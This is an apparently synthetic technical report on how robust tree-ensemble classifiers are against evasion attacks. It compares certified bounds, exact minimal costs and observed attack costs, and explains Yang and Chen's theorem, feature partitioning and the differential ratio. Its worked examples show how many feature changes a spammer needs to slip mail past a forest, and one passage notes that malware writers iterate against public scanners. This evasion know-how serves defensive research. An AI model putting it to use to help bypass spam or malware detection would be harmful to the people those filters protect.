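# Practical robustness measures for classifiers: the differential ratio, flip probabilities and worst-case bounds

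## Evasion attacks and three ways to state an attacker's cost

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the share of words in an email that contain a dollar sign. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input's features at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without altering the classifier or its training data. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the example of a spammer who writes "che@p" for "cheap". People can still read the word, but a filter that counts "cheap" misses it. By convention, the malicious label is positive, so the attacker wants the classifier to label a positive input negative.

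To find the attacker's cost of evading a classifier, a researcher can try to prove that no attack costs less than a certain amount, compute the minimum cost exactly, or run an attack and record its cost. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same classifier and email.

### Trees, forests and votes

Decision trees illustrate this well because a small one can be checked by hand. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an input starts at the top node, called the root, and moves down to a leaf, which holds the label. Each node along the way compares one feature with a fixed threshold and sends the input left if the value is at or below the threshold, and right otherwise. A feature can therefore change a lot without any effect, and then a tiny further change across a threshold can change the label.

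An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. The trees differ because the training procedure gives each one its own random sample of the training data and picks the feature at each node from a random subset of all features. The forest labels an input by majority vote.

The vote margin is the number of positive votes above the minimum that keeps the label positive. In a hypothetical forest of 100 trees where a tie counts as positive, an input with 70 positive votes has a margin of 20, so the attacker must change the votes of 21 trees to make the label negative. Other ensembles add up positive and negative leaf values instead of counting votes, and the sign of the total decides the label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, call this total the signed margin, and it serves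 the same purpose as the vote margin.

### The cost function

Fan Yang and Zhiyuan Chen, two researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, wrote down the attacker's cost in a form that covers most of the cases of interest. In Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, the cost of turning an input x into an altered input x′ is

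c(x, x′) = Σ c_j · dist(x_j, x′_j)

The sum runs over the features. x_j is the value of feature j before the attack and x′_j its value afterwards, dist measures how different the two values are, and the weight c_j says how hard feature j is to change. (A workshop version of the work followed a year later: Yang, Chen and Gangopadhyay (2019), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Tree-based Models Against Evasion Attacks*.)

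In the simplest case, dist equals 1 if the attacker changed the feature and 0 if not, and all the weights equal 1. The cost is then the number of features changed. For spam, as Zhang and colleagues point out, this is often the number of altered words, which is easy to interpret. However, this cost ignores the size of each change, so cutting the share of dollar signs from 0.2 to 0.05 has the same cost as cutting it from 0.06 to 0.05.

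Kantchelian and colleagues also measure distance by the total movement over all features and by the largest movement of any single feature. The largest movement is popular in research on images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. It is useless for yes/no features, because every successful attack has a largest movement of exactly 1. A robustness figure in one of these units cannot be converted into a figure in another.

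Equal weights are convenient, but they approximate some attackers' costs badly. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) set the cost of changing a phishing website by how long the change takes. A change that the operator can make within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, costs one unit. A change that needs weeks, such as building up real traffic to the site, costs four. They cite measurements that put the median phishing campaign at under 21 hours, so a change that takes weeks is mostly worthless to the attacker. In a stricter version, they assign an infinite cost to completely faking these slow features. The units are a judgement about effort and do not convert to money, but the ordering of the costs seems hard to dispute, and Allagan and colleagues argue that their main conclusions depend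 only on that ordering.

### Three small trees and one spam email

Yang and Chen illustrate the problem with a filter made of three tiny decision trees. Each feature except the last is the share of words that contain a particular word or symbol. The last feature counts capital letters.

- Tree f1 labels an email spam if the word "remove" occurs in it at all. If it does not, f1 labels the email spam when the share of dollar signs is above 0.05.
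- Tree f2 labels an email spam if the share of exclamation marks is above 0.378. If it is not, f2 labels the email spam when the share of "000" is above 0.25.
- Tree f3 labels an email spam if the share of dollar signs is above 0.05. If it is not, f3 labels the email spam when there are more than 64 capital letters.

The spammer starts with an email that all three trees label spam. The table gives the features of this email and of three altered versions, with the changed values in bold.

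| Version of the email | "remove" | Dollar sign | Exclamation mark | "000" | Capitals | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Fools f1 | 0 | **0.05** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 1 |
| Fools f1 and f3 | 0 | **0.05** | 0.4 | 0.3 | **64** | 2 |
| Fools f1 and f2 | 0 | **0.05** | **0.378** | **0.25** | 100 | 3 |

If the filter consists of f1 alone, one change is enough. The email does not contain "remove", so only the dollar signs keep it in the spam class.

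With all three trees and a majority vote, the spammer has to flip two of the votes. The easiest pair to flip is f1 and f3, because both depend on dollar signs. Lowering the number of dollar signs flips f1 and sends the email to the second test in f3, where its 100 capitals still get it classified as spam. Lowering the capitals to 64 flips f3 as well. No single change is enough, so the spammer needs two changes, one more than with a single tree.

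Yang and Chen then consider a filter that uses only trees f1 and f2 and accepts an email only if both label it "not spam". The two trees share no features, so the spammer needs one change for f1 and two more for f2, three in total. The same rule takes four changes with f2 and f3, and only two with f1 and f3. Both of these counts are computed here from the thresholds; the paper gives "at least three" for f2 and f3.

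The example is meant to show the benefit of picking a random subset of trees for each email, but some of the gain comes from a change in the rule. If all three trees stay in use and the filter labels an email "not spam" only when all of them agree, the spammer needs four changes (computed here), even without random selection. Such a strict rule would presumably also block more legitimate mail. The example does show clearly that the number of trees matters less than how many features they share.

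### The ordering

The minimal evasion cost for a given input is the smallest cost of any change that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Kantchelian and colleagues state it as the problem of minimising the distance between x and x′, subject to the classifier giving them different labels. For the spam email and the pair f1 and f2, the minimal cost is three.

A certified lower bound is a number for which somebody has a proof that the minimal evasion cost cannot fall below it. An observed attack cost is what some particular attack spent before it succeeded. An attack that succeeds at cost 10 shows that the minimum is at most 10, and it leaves open whether a cleverer attacker could have done it for 4. Chen and colleagues spell this out for the largest-movement distance, but the logic is the same for any cost:

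**certified lower bound ≤ minimal evasion cost ≤ observed attack cost**

All three figures have to refer to the same input, cost function and set of permitted changes. If the attacker can alter features in one that are fixed in another, the ordering can fail to hold.

The pair f1 and f2 illustrates all three numbers. A theorem of Yang and Chen, which counts the trees that each feature could affect, gives a lower bound of two changes for this email. The true minimum is three. A spammer who changes dollar signs, capitals, exclamation marks and "000" in that order, stopping as soon as the email gets through, needs four changes (computed here). The second change is wasted because neither f1 nor f2 uses capitals. Half of the gap between two and four therefore comes from the looseness of the theorem's bound, and half from the inefficiency of the attack.

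Both faults occur in real ensembles. A proof can be looser than necessary. For example, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) compared two verification programs, Veritas and Merge, on a 50-tree model for recognising handwritten digits. Veritas gave a tighter bound on the model's output every time, and in 15.5% of cases this changed the course of the search and led to a better certified lower bound for the same model.

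According to *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), attacks that see only the model's decisions are usually ineffective against tree models because the output changes in steps. Most small changes to the input have no visible effect, so the attacker learns nothing about which direction to search. A defender who tests a forest with such an attack will overestimate its robustness.

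Computing the minimum itself shows which side is at fault. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every forest. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) nevertheless describes exact checks as generally possible for decision trees, despite the heavy computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

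An exact search can show whether an attack missed ways to evade a classifier. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, let the attacker change 42 features of a malicious network connection within fixed limits and measured how many connections intrusion detectors still caught. One attack tried only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could have missed a threshold in between. With limits that let a typical feature roughly double, a random forest still caught 99.8% of the connections under this attack. Zaro describes such figures as the worst case over the attacks tried, not a certified bound. An exact search on a smaller sample put the true figure between 99.8% and 99.9%, so the attack had missed very little. With much wider limits, the attack again left 99.8%, while the exact search gave 98.8% to 99.3%. The attack looks slightly too weak there,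 though some of the difference may come from the smaller sample.

Yang and Chen use the differential ratio to estimate how vulnerable a feature is from the way it splits the training data. This estimate has no guaranteed place in the ordering. It describes a feature, whereas the three quantities above are costs of getting one input past the classifier. Yang and Chen call it a more realistic estimation of robustness that gives no worst-case bound. It may well track what attackers need, but establishing that would take experiments.

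### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks, which rest on very strong assumptions, mainly to test a system against the worst case. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

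Yang and Chen make a similar distinction. Attackers with complete knowledge, who are often insiders, know the trees and can test changes in private. Attackers with incomplete knowledge can only guess which features matter and observe the detector's output. This second case is more common and does not require much skill. Malware writers upload their programs to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep modifying them until the scanners stop flagging them.

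Of the three costs, only the observed attack cost depends on what the attacker knows, and it rises when the attacker knows less. The minimal evasion cost depends only on the classifier, the input and the permitted changes, and a certified lower bound holds even against an attacker who knows everything. For this reason, Kantchelian and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's information.

How much a query limit raises the attacker's cost varies, and defenders should not count on a large increase. Allagan and colleagues compared exact minimal costs with those found by a simple step-by-step search limited to 50, 100 or 500 queries to the phishing detector. Against detectors with the full set of features, an attacker with a budget of two units failed to get phishing sites through more often when queries were limited, but the failure rate rose by at most 8 percentage points. This result comes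 from one rather dated benchmark with 30 features, each with at most three possible values, and a larger search space could protect the defender better.

A defender has reasons to want both an observed figure and a certified bound. The number of changes attackers are observed to need can drop suddenly when somebody finds a better attack. NIST warns that many defences have only experiments behind them and that new techniques may defeat them, a problem a certified bound does not have. But a certified bound is little help in choosing between two filters if it is two changes for both, while attackers need four changes against one and nine against the other. It also doesn't help a defender decide which features to stop relying on. According to Yang and Chen, results in practice usually look better than their theorem because many changes to a feature that a tree uses do not alter the tree's vote,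 but the proof has to assume that they do.

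## A worst-case guarantee for tree ensembles and why it certifies so little

The theorem behind the certified bound of two changes for trees f1 and f2 uses only one number per feature, the count of trees in which that feature could matter to a positive label. This makes it easy to prove and quick to apply, but on a realistic spam filter it certifies nothing for any email.

### The theorem and its proof

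Yang and Chen call a root-to-leaf path in a tree a critical path if its leaf is positive. Every email that a tree labels spam has followed one of that tree's critical paths. The critical count of a feature is the number of trees in which it lies on at least one critical path. In the three-tree filter, the dollar sign has a critical count of two, because it lies on critical paths in f1 and f3. The other four features each have a count of one.

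Theorem 1 concerns a forest of M trees and an attacker who changes k features. Let t1 be a number that the critical counts of any k features, added together, never exceed. If an input has at least

⌈M/2⌉ + t1

positive votes, it keeps its positive label whatever the attacker does to k features. Here ⌈M/2⌉ is half the number of trees, rounded up, and a tie counts as positive. The attacker therefore has to change at least k + 1 features. If features differ in cost and any k of them cost at least t2 together, the attacker also has to pay more than t2.

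This holds because a tree that labels the input positive can change its vote only if the attacker changes a feature on the critical path the input followed in that tree. If none of those features change, every test on the path has the same outcome and the input reaches the same positive leaf. Each lost vote is therefore included in the critical count of at least one changed feature, so the number of lost votes is at most the sum of the critical counts of the k changed features. That sum is at most t1, so at least ⌈M/2⌉ positive votes remain. Trees that switch from negative to positive only add to them.

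For the pair f1 and f2, no feature has a critical count above one, so t1 is 1 for a single change. The theorem requires half the number of trees plus t1 positive votes, which is 1 + 1 = 2. The example email has both votes, so the spammer needs at least two changes. The true minimum is three, but the theorem cannot prove this because t1 rises to 2 for two changes, and the email would then need three votes from two trees.

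With all three trees and a majority vote, the theorem certifies nothing, even though the spammer actually needs two changes to flip the result. A change to the dollar signs can affect two trees, so guaranteeing an email's classification against one change would take 2 + 2 = 4 positive votes (computed here), and there are only three trees.

### An empty guarantee on Spambase

Larger forests have the same problem, and it is usually worse. Yang and Chen trained an ordinary random forest of 100 trees on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and counted the trees that use each feature. Nine features appear in at least 80 trees, and 22 appear in at least 50.

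The number of trees that use a feature can be higher than its critical count, since a feature might appear only on paths to negative leaves. In fully grown trees, though, the two numbers are the same. Training splits a node only if its emails include both spam and legitimate mail, and it continues until each leaf contains only one kind. Every split therefore has a positive leaf below it, and every feature the tree uses lies on a critical path. Emails with identical features but different labels can cause rare exceptions. The original random forest algorithm grows its trees fully, with no limit on the number of leaves.

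If the Spambase trees are fully grown, the most used feature has a critical count of at least 80. The theorem then requires at least 50 + 80 = 130 positive votes to certify that one change won't flip an email's classification, so even a unanimous vote of the forest's 100 trees is not enough (computed here).

Spreading the features more evenly across the trees would help, but not much. The 22 most used features account for at least 9 × 80 + 13 × 50 = 1,370 uses. If there were no other uses and these were spread evenly over the 57 features, each feature would appear in 24 or 25 trees. An email that every tree classifies the same way can lose 50 votes and keep its label, so the theorem would certify that it survives two changes, but never three (computed here). The guarantee stays this small because each tree uses too many features. For comparison, Yang and Chen's simulated attacker needed 4.1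 changes on average against an ordinary random forest.

### Where the slack comes from

The bound is pessimistic partly because it adds up critical counts, which can count the same tree more than once. Tree f1 tests both "remove" and dollar signs, so changing both adds two to the sum, even though f1 casts only one vote. In the Spambase forest, the counts of the nine most used features add up to at least 720, but the forest has only 100 trees and therefore 100 votes.

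The theorem also uses the same counts for every email. Tree f2 labels the example email spam at its first test, because the share of exclamation marks is 0.4. It never reaches the test for "000", so changing "000" alone has no effect. The critical count includes f2 anyway, because "000" matters for other emails. It even includes trees that already label the email negative and so have no positive vote to lose. In a second email, identical except that the share of exclamation marks is 0.2, the vote of f2 does depend on "000", and the spammer can fool both trees by changing "000" and the dollar signs. Yang and Chen use this second email to show that their bound is tight. They are right that no higher number holds for every email with two positive votes, but that is of little help to a defender who wants to know about the first email.

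A change on the right path may still fail to flip the vote. If the spammer lowers the exclamation marks in the original email to 0.378, f2 moves on to the test for "000" and labels the email spam there. If the spammer adds the word "remove", f1 labels the email spam one step earlier.

The most awkward problem is that two trees may need different values of the same feature to change their votes. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees and a feature whose value is 11. The attacker can move it by at most 2, to anywhere from 9 to 13. One tree changes its vote if the value drops to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can change either of the first two votes, but no single value changes both, so the majority vote is safe. A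 method that only counts the trees a feature can affect would treat two of the three votes as lost.

Finally, Theorem 1 lets the attacker set a changed feature to any value, but limits on the size of each change can matter more than limits on the number of changes. Zaro's random forest for intrusion detection held up well even though the attacker could change every feature under their control at once, each within fixed limits. A guarantee based on the number of changed features would be useless against that attack.

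### A tighter bound from the paths an input takes

A defender can get rid of the double counting and the irrelevant paths and still have a proof. Take a particular input x with p positive votes. For each feature j, let T_j be the set of trees that vote positive and test feature j on the path that x takes. If the attacker changes the features in a set S, then

positive votes left ≥ p − |∪ T_j|, where the union runs over the features j in S.

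The union contains each affected tree once, however many of its features the attacker changes. The proof is almost the same as before. If a tree tests none of the changed features on x's path, the altered input follows the same path to the same leaf. Tests of changed features elsewhere in that tree make no difference, because the input can reach them only if a test on its original path comes out differently. To certify that x survives k changes, the defender checks that at least ⌈M/2⌉ votes are left for every choice of k features.

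Suppose that all 100 trees in a forest vote positive on an email. One feature lies on the paths of 35 trees and another on the paths of 30, and 20 trees test both. Changing the two features affects 35 + 30 − 20 = 45 trees, which leaves 55 positive votes, so the label holds. Without subtracting the overlap, the count would be 65, which would leave only 35 positive votes and certify nothing, even though it includes only the relevant paths. The email's label survives any two feature changes if no other pair of features affects more than 50 trees.

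Checking every set of k features takes time but is manageable for small k. With 57 features, there are 1,596 pairs and 395,010 sets of four (computed here).

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, certify forests with this kind of bound. They check whether the few features an attacker can choose together cover enough correct trees to overturn the vote. Their fast version adds the sizes of the largest sets T_j, as in the example's total of 65. Their exhaustive version goes through the combinations of features and counts each tree once, as in the total of 45.

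The bound also treats increases and decreases separately. When a feature's value is at or below a test's threshold, only an increase can change the outcome, and when it is above, only a decrease can. The attacker cannot both increase and decrease the same feature. If the second feature is on the paths of 30 trees, and an increase could affect 18 of them and a decrease the other 12, the attacker can affect at most 18. This removes some of the conflicts between trees, but not all, because it ignores the exact thresholds.

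In the small spam filter, the path-based bound does no better than Theorem 1 (computed here). For the pair f1 and f2, changing dollar signs and exclamation marks touches both paths, so the bound again certifies only that the email's classification survives one change. With three trees and a majority vote, the dollar sign lies on two of the three paths, so the bound certifies nothing. The remaining problem is that the bound counts every touched tree as a lost vote.

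A further refinement fixes this: for each set S, the defender counts only the trees that the attacker could flip by changing features in S alone. No attack on these features can flip more trees than that, so the bound is still valid. For the example email, changing dollar signs and exclamation marks flips f1 but not f2, because the high share of "000" keeps f2's prediction unchanged. No other pair of features flips both trees, so the spammer needs at least three changes. With three trees, no single change flips more than one tree, so the spammer needs at least two changes. Both bounds now equal the true minimum (computed here).

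This check takes little computation for a single tree. Calzavara and colleagues' 2023 paper describes how to find, for each leaf, the range of feature values that leads to it and the input's distance from that range. If distance is measured by the number of changed features, the defender counts the features that lie outside the range. The check doesn't test whether the changes that fool different trees are compatible. This interaction between trees is the main reason exact verification is so hard for forests in general, and the exact solvers that handle it need far more computation.

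### Trees that share no features

The defender can also train the forest to make the proof easy. Calzavara and colleagues (2023) propose large-spread ensembles, in which two trees may use the same feature only if their thresholds for it are more than twice as far apart as the attacker can move the feature. No single change can then cross thresholds in two trees, so the attacks on individual trees never conflict and their sizes add up. Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary forest and prune it until it meets this condition. Verification then takes seconds on standard hardware. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to ensembles that add up leaf values.

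If the attacker can move a feature any distance, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, so the condition holds only if the trees share no features (derived here). Theorem 1 works well for such forests because every critical count is at most one, so k changes flip at most k votes. For example, if 9 of 11 trees vote positive, the input keeps its positive label after any three changes, because at least 6 positive votes remain, which is still a majority (computed here).

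Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, prove a similar guarantee for voting ensembles of any kind of model, provided the models use disjoint sets of features. The number of feature changes guaranteed not to alter the prediction is half the gap between the winning label's votes and the runner-up's, rounded down. With 9 votes against 2, this again gives three. For two classes, the formula agrees with Theorem 1 (computed here). The guarantee also covers an attacker who changes the same features in the training data. It is tight if changing a feature can always flip the vote of the model that uses it. A real model may be harder to fool, so the guarantee may understate the ensemble's robustness.

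But 57 features cannot give 100 trees separate features, let alone useful ones. Calzavara and colleagues' 2020 method, called feature partitioning, therefore divides the features repeatedly. The defender chooses b, the number of feature changes the forest should withstand. Each division splits the features at random into 2b + 1 sets of roughly equal size and gives each set its own tree. In each division, an attacker who changes b features can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1, a majority, are unaffected.

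The defender then randomly splits the features again and trains another 2b + 1 trees. After r rounds, the forest has r(2b + 1) trees. Each feature appears in at most one tree per round, so changing b features affects at most rb trees. If a round's trees together do no better on the training data than always predicting the most common label, the defender discards them and tries another split.

A tree that the attack leaves untouched can still be wrong. *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the work, states the resulting condition. An input is safe from b changes by construction only if fewer than r/2 trees, rounded up, mislabel it before the attack, where r is the number of rounds. With b = 2 and r = 60, the ensemble has 300 trees, and at most 29 may be wrong.

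This is quite strict, and it probably explains why the best results come from forests built to withstand more changes than the attacker makes. With b = 4 and 33 rounds, there are 297 trees, but two changes can affect at most 66 of them. The vote is then still correct even if 82 trees were wrong to begin with (computed here). However, each tree can use only about six features instead of about eleven.

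### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The 2020 experiments on Spambase compared an ordinary random forest with partitioned forests of about 100 trees. Accuracy under attack is the share of test emails that the forest labels correctly and would still label correctly whatever permitted change the attacker made. It covers both legitimate mail and spam, and the attacker can give the changed features any value.

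| Forest | No attack | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Partitioned, b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Partitioned, b = 2 | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Partitioned, b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

The partitioned forests hold up much better under attack, but the one with b = 5 mislabels 14% of emails when nobody attacks, against 4% for the ordinary forest. Most people would not accept a mail filter that makes three and a half times as many mistakes. Even the 77% is less impressive than it looks, because a filter that labels every email legitimate scores about 61% on this dataset, and no attack can change its labels.

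The results for the ordinary forest suggest that Theorem 1 certifies so little partly because the forest is easy to fool. One change is enough to mislabel about 40% of the emails that this forest gets right, and two changes are enough for about 81% (computed here). No valid bound could certify much for those emails. Yang and Chen's average of 4.1 changes on the same dataset is therefore probably so high partly because their attack was weak. The comparison is rough because the forests are different, and Yang and Chen attacked only spam and replaced each changed value with the average for legitimate mail.

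The gap between ordinary and partitioned forests was smaller in the 2021 experiments. Calzavara and colleagues tuned all the methods for accuracy under attack and limited the ordinary forest's trees to 16 leaves. Its accuracy was 76.6% after one change and 44.9% after two, compared with 83.7% and 78.2% for partitioned forests. In 2020, only the partitioned forests had a leaf limit, which may explain much of the ordinary forest's collapse. Against a single change, trees trained on random, overlapping subsets of the features did as well as partitioned ones. Without an attack, the partitioned forest tuned for two changes classified 86.6% of emails correctly, compared with 90.2% for the corresponding ordinary forest.

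Partitioning stops being worthwhile on a small dataset of wines with only 13 features. After three changes, the partitioned forest kept an accuracy of 61.1%, while a competing method kept 73.8% by giving every wine the most common label.

The certification method did well on the forests it was designed for. On a breast cancer dataset, with about 300 trees and b = 3, an exhaustive search found that accuracy after three changes was 78.1%. The exhaustive bound certified 76.3% and the fast bound 73.7%. With b = 4, both bounds matched the true figure of 79.8%. Marcuzzi's earlier thesis on the method, *Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples* (2019), reports that for one change both bounds were off by 1.6% on the breast cancer data and by 8% on Spambase, relative to the true accuracy.

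The bounds certify nothing if the attacker makes more changes than the forest was built for. With b = 2 and three changes, the true accuracy on the breast cancer data was still 64.9%, but both bounds certified 0%. The few changed features can then appear in more than half of the trees, and the method assumes the attacker flips every one of those trees. The attacker would need to flip nearly all of them at once and often can't, so a certified accuracy of 0% means only that the method found no proof of robustness.

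The bounds are much faster than exhaustive search. For three changes, the search took about an hour per input on average, while the fast bound took 3.3 milliseconds. The fast bound failed to clear 20% of the inputs, and the exhaustive bound reduced this to 18%. Running the search only on the remaining inputs cut the average time to 36 seconds, so the bounds are useful as a filter even for a defender who wants exact answers.

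How much accuracy partitioning loses depends mostly on how many features are informative. In Spambase, 26 of the 57 features account for 90% of the importance in a random forest, so with b = 5 each of the 11 sets gets two or three of them. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Calzavara and colleagues could certify what they consider reasonable accuracy against more than 20 changed pixels.

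Hammoudeh and Lowd also got larger guarantees on images than on tables of data. Half of their predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were guaranteed against changes to at least 12 pixels. For the two tables, the median guarantee covered 4 features on Weather and 3 on Ames. With the best previous method, which takes a vote over many copies of the input with most features hidden, the medians were 10 pixels on MNIST and one feature on each table.

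## The differential ratio and how it is calculated

Under Theorem 1, "remove", dollar signs, exclamation marks and "000" count as equally dangerous for the pair f1 and f2, because each has a critical count of one. Yang and Chen needed a finer measure because they wanted to train forests that rely less on the features most useful to attackers. They call a feature vulnerable if changing it is likely to turn a positive label negative. The differential ratio estimates this likelihood from the training data at the splits that test the feature.

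### The ratio at one split

For a node n that tests feature A, the differential ratio is

d(A, n) = |p₊(left) − p₊(right)| · |n| / |T|

Here p₊(left) and p₊(right) are the shares of positives among the training inputs that go down each branch. |n| is the number of training inputs that reach the node, and |T| is the number in the whole training set.

The factor |n|/|T| estimates how likely a new input is to reach the node, assuming new inputs resemble the training data. It equals 1 at the root and shrinks further down the tree. A split that few training inputs reach always has a low ratio.

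The difference between the two shares estimates how much the attacker gains by moving an input into the other branch. Suppose 90% of the training emails in one branch are spam, and 10% in the other. A spammer whose email is in the first branch gains a lot by moving it to the second. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the spammer gains little. Yang and Chen assume that a spam email at the node is probably in the branch with the larger share of spam, which may be wrong if that branch is small.

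Their first candidate for this factor was a product:

p₊(left) · (1 − p₊(right))

The left branch is the one with the larger share of positives. The first term approximates the chance that the tree labels the email spam before the move, and the second approximates the chance that it labels the email legitimate afterward. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.81.

Yang and Chen dropped the product for two reasons. It isn't symmetric, so the same split scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the branches swap names. It is also above zero when the right branch has the larger share of positives, even though moving the email there doesn't help the attacker.

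These reasons are not very convincing, because always putting the branch with more positives first would solve both problems. A better reason is that the product isn't zero for a useless split. If half the emails in each branch are spam, an attacker gains nothing by crossing the threshold, yet the product is 0.25, while the difference is correctly zero (computed here).

The two formulas are closely related (derived here):

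p₊(left)(1 − p₊(right)) − p₊(right)(1 − p₊(left)) = p₊(left) − p₊(right)

The difference is therefore the estimated chance that the move turns spam into "not spam", minus the estimated chance of the reverse. This makes the differential ratio a net figure, not the probability that changing the feature flips a prediction.

### The example with corrected numbers

Yang and Chen give illustrative counts for trees f1 and f2, each with 2,000 training emails. In f1, 900 emails contain "remove", and 800 of them are spam. The other 1,100 go on to the dollar-sign test, where 100 are above the threshold (90 of them spam) and 1,000 are at or below it (100 of them spam). In f2, the test for "000" also receives 1,100 emails. It splits them into a group of 600, of which 400 are spam, and a group of 500, of which 50 are spam. The table gives the ratio for all four splits, computed for this report.

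| Tree | Feature | Share of data at the node | Spam share above threshold | Spam share at or below threshold | Differential ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | "remove" | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| f1 | Dollar sign | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| f2 | Exclamation mark | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| f2 | "000" | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The paper works out two of these, and both printed results are wrong. For the dollar sign, the formula gives

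|0.1 − 0.9| × 1,100/2,000 = 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44

but the paper has 0.88. For "000" it has 0.62 instead of 0.31. Both printed values are twice the correct ones, as if the training set had 1,000 emails. They are also impossible. Two shares can differ by at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed the share of data at the node, which is 0.55 here. Since both values are off by the same factor, the dollar sign still ranks above "000".

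The four features have identical critical counts, but their ratios range from 0.31 to 0.72. "Remove" has the highest ratio, even though the spammer's email doesn't contain that word and changing the feature would achieve nothing.

### Why information gain ranks the splits differently

Tree-training programs already score splits, and a feature that separates spam from legitimate mail well is often a good target for attackers too. Yang and Chen therefore considered using one of these scores, information gain, to measure vulnerability. It is the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the label:

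IG(n) = H(n) − ( |left|/|n| · H(left) + |right|/|n| · H(right) )

H is the entropy, which is 0 if all the emails have the same label and 1 if half are spam. The formula takes the entropy at the node and subtracts the average entropy of the two branches, weighted by their size.

Information gain ranks the two splits in the opposite order, at 0.19 for the dollar sign and 0.26 for "000". Yang and Chen explain that information gain takes into account the entropy before the split and the size of each branch, while the difference in shares ignores both. The dollar-sign split has one branch that is mostly spam and another that is mostly legitimate, so changing the feature is more likely to turn a positive into a negative. They attribute the higher gain for "000" mostly to the higher entropy before the split, which is not directly connected with vulnerability.

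The numbers fit this explanation. The dollar-sign split lowers the entropy from 0.664 to 0.469, and the "000" split lowers it from 0.976 to 0.714 (computed here). The branches of the dollar-sign split are purer on average, but the emails at the "000" node were more mixed before the split.

However, the entropy before the split depends on the sizes of the branches. Only 100 of the 1,100 emails at the dollar-sign node are in the branch with 90% spam, so spam makes up just 17% of the node. The ranking reverses because this branch is so small. If the two branches were the same size, half the emails at the node would be spam and the information gain would be 0.53, about twice that of "000" (computed here).

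An older score called the twoing rule makes this easier to see. For two classes, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, write it as

a(1 − a) · (p₊(left) − p₊(right))²

where a is the fraction of the node's inputs that go left. The rule uses the same difference in shares as the differential ratio, but it squares the difference and multiplies it by a factor that is largest when the branches are equal in size. It gives 0.053 for the dollar sign and 0.080 for "000", the same order as information gain, even though the entropy before the split doesn't appear in it. Gini impurity, another common basis for choosing splits, also leads to this order, because for two classes its gain is exactly twice the twoing score (both computed here).

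It makes sense to consider the size of the branches during training, since a split that separates 100 emails from 1,000 does little to sort most of the mail. But a spammer with one of those 100 emails only cares how much better the email would do in the other branch. The differential ratio comes closer to measuring that improvement, though it may mislead a defender who wants to know how much spam could get through in total.

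### From single splits to a whole forest

A tree can test the same feature at several nodes, and a forest has many trees. To get one number per feature, Yang and Chen take the largest ratio among the nodes in each tree that test the feature, and then average over all the trees:

d(A) = (1/M) · Σ over trees f of [ max d(A, n) over the nodes n in f that test A ]

M is the number of trees, and a tree that never tests the feature contributes zero. The formula printed in the paper has a second sum, over the nodes, with the maximum inside it. Taken literally, the formula would add up the ratios of all the nodes, but the paper's text describes the calculation given here. Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, also describes the weights in the 2019 version by Yang and colleagues as based on each feature's maximum, averaged over the trees.

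The two readings can give different results. If a tree tests a feature at three nodes with ratios of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, the maximum is 0.30 and the sum is 0.55. Using the maximum always keeps the final figure between 0 and 1, while a sum could exceed 1 and would penalise a feature for appearing in many small splits.

Yang and Chen choose the maximum to capture the most vulnerable use of the feature in each tree, which they call the worst case. The term is a little confusing, because the maximum reflects only the worst node in a tree, judged by averages over the training data. An attacker may therefore still find an email that is easier to disguise than the ratio suggests.

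The average over trees reflects both how often the forest uses a feature, as the critical count does, and how much each use matters. Suppose 20 trees in a forest of 100 test one feature, with a maximum ratio of 0.6 in each, and 90 trees test another, with a maximum of 0.2 in each. The overall ratios are 0.12 and 0.18 (computed here). The second feature still scores higher, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of the 4.5 given by the tree counts alone.

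### Splits with more than two branches

Some trees have a separate branch for each value of a feature such as the network protocol. For these, Yang and Chen divide the branches into those with mostly positive training inputs and those with mostly negative ones. They pool the inputs in each group and compare the two shares:

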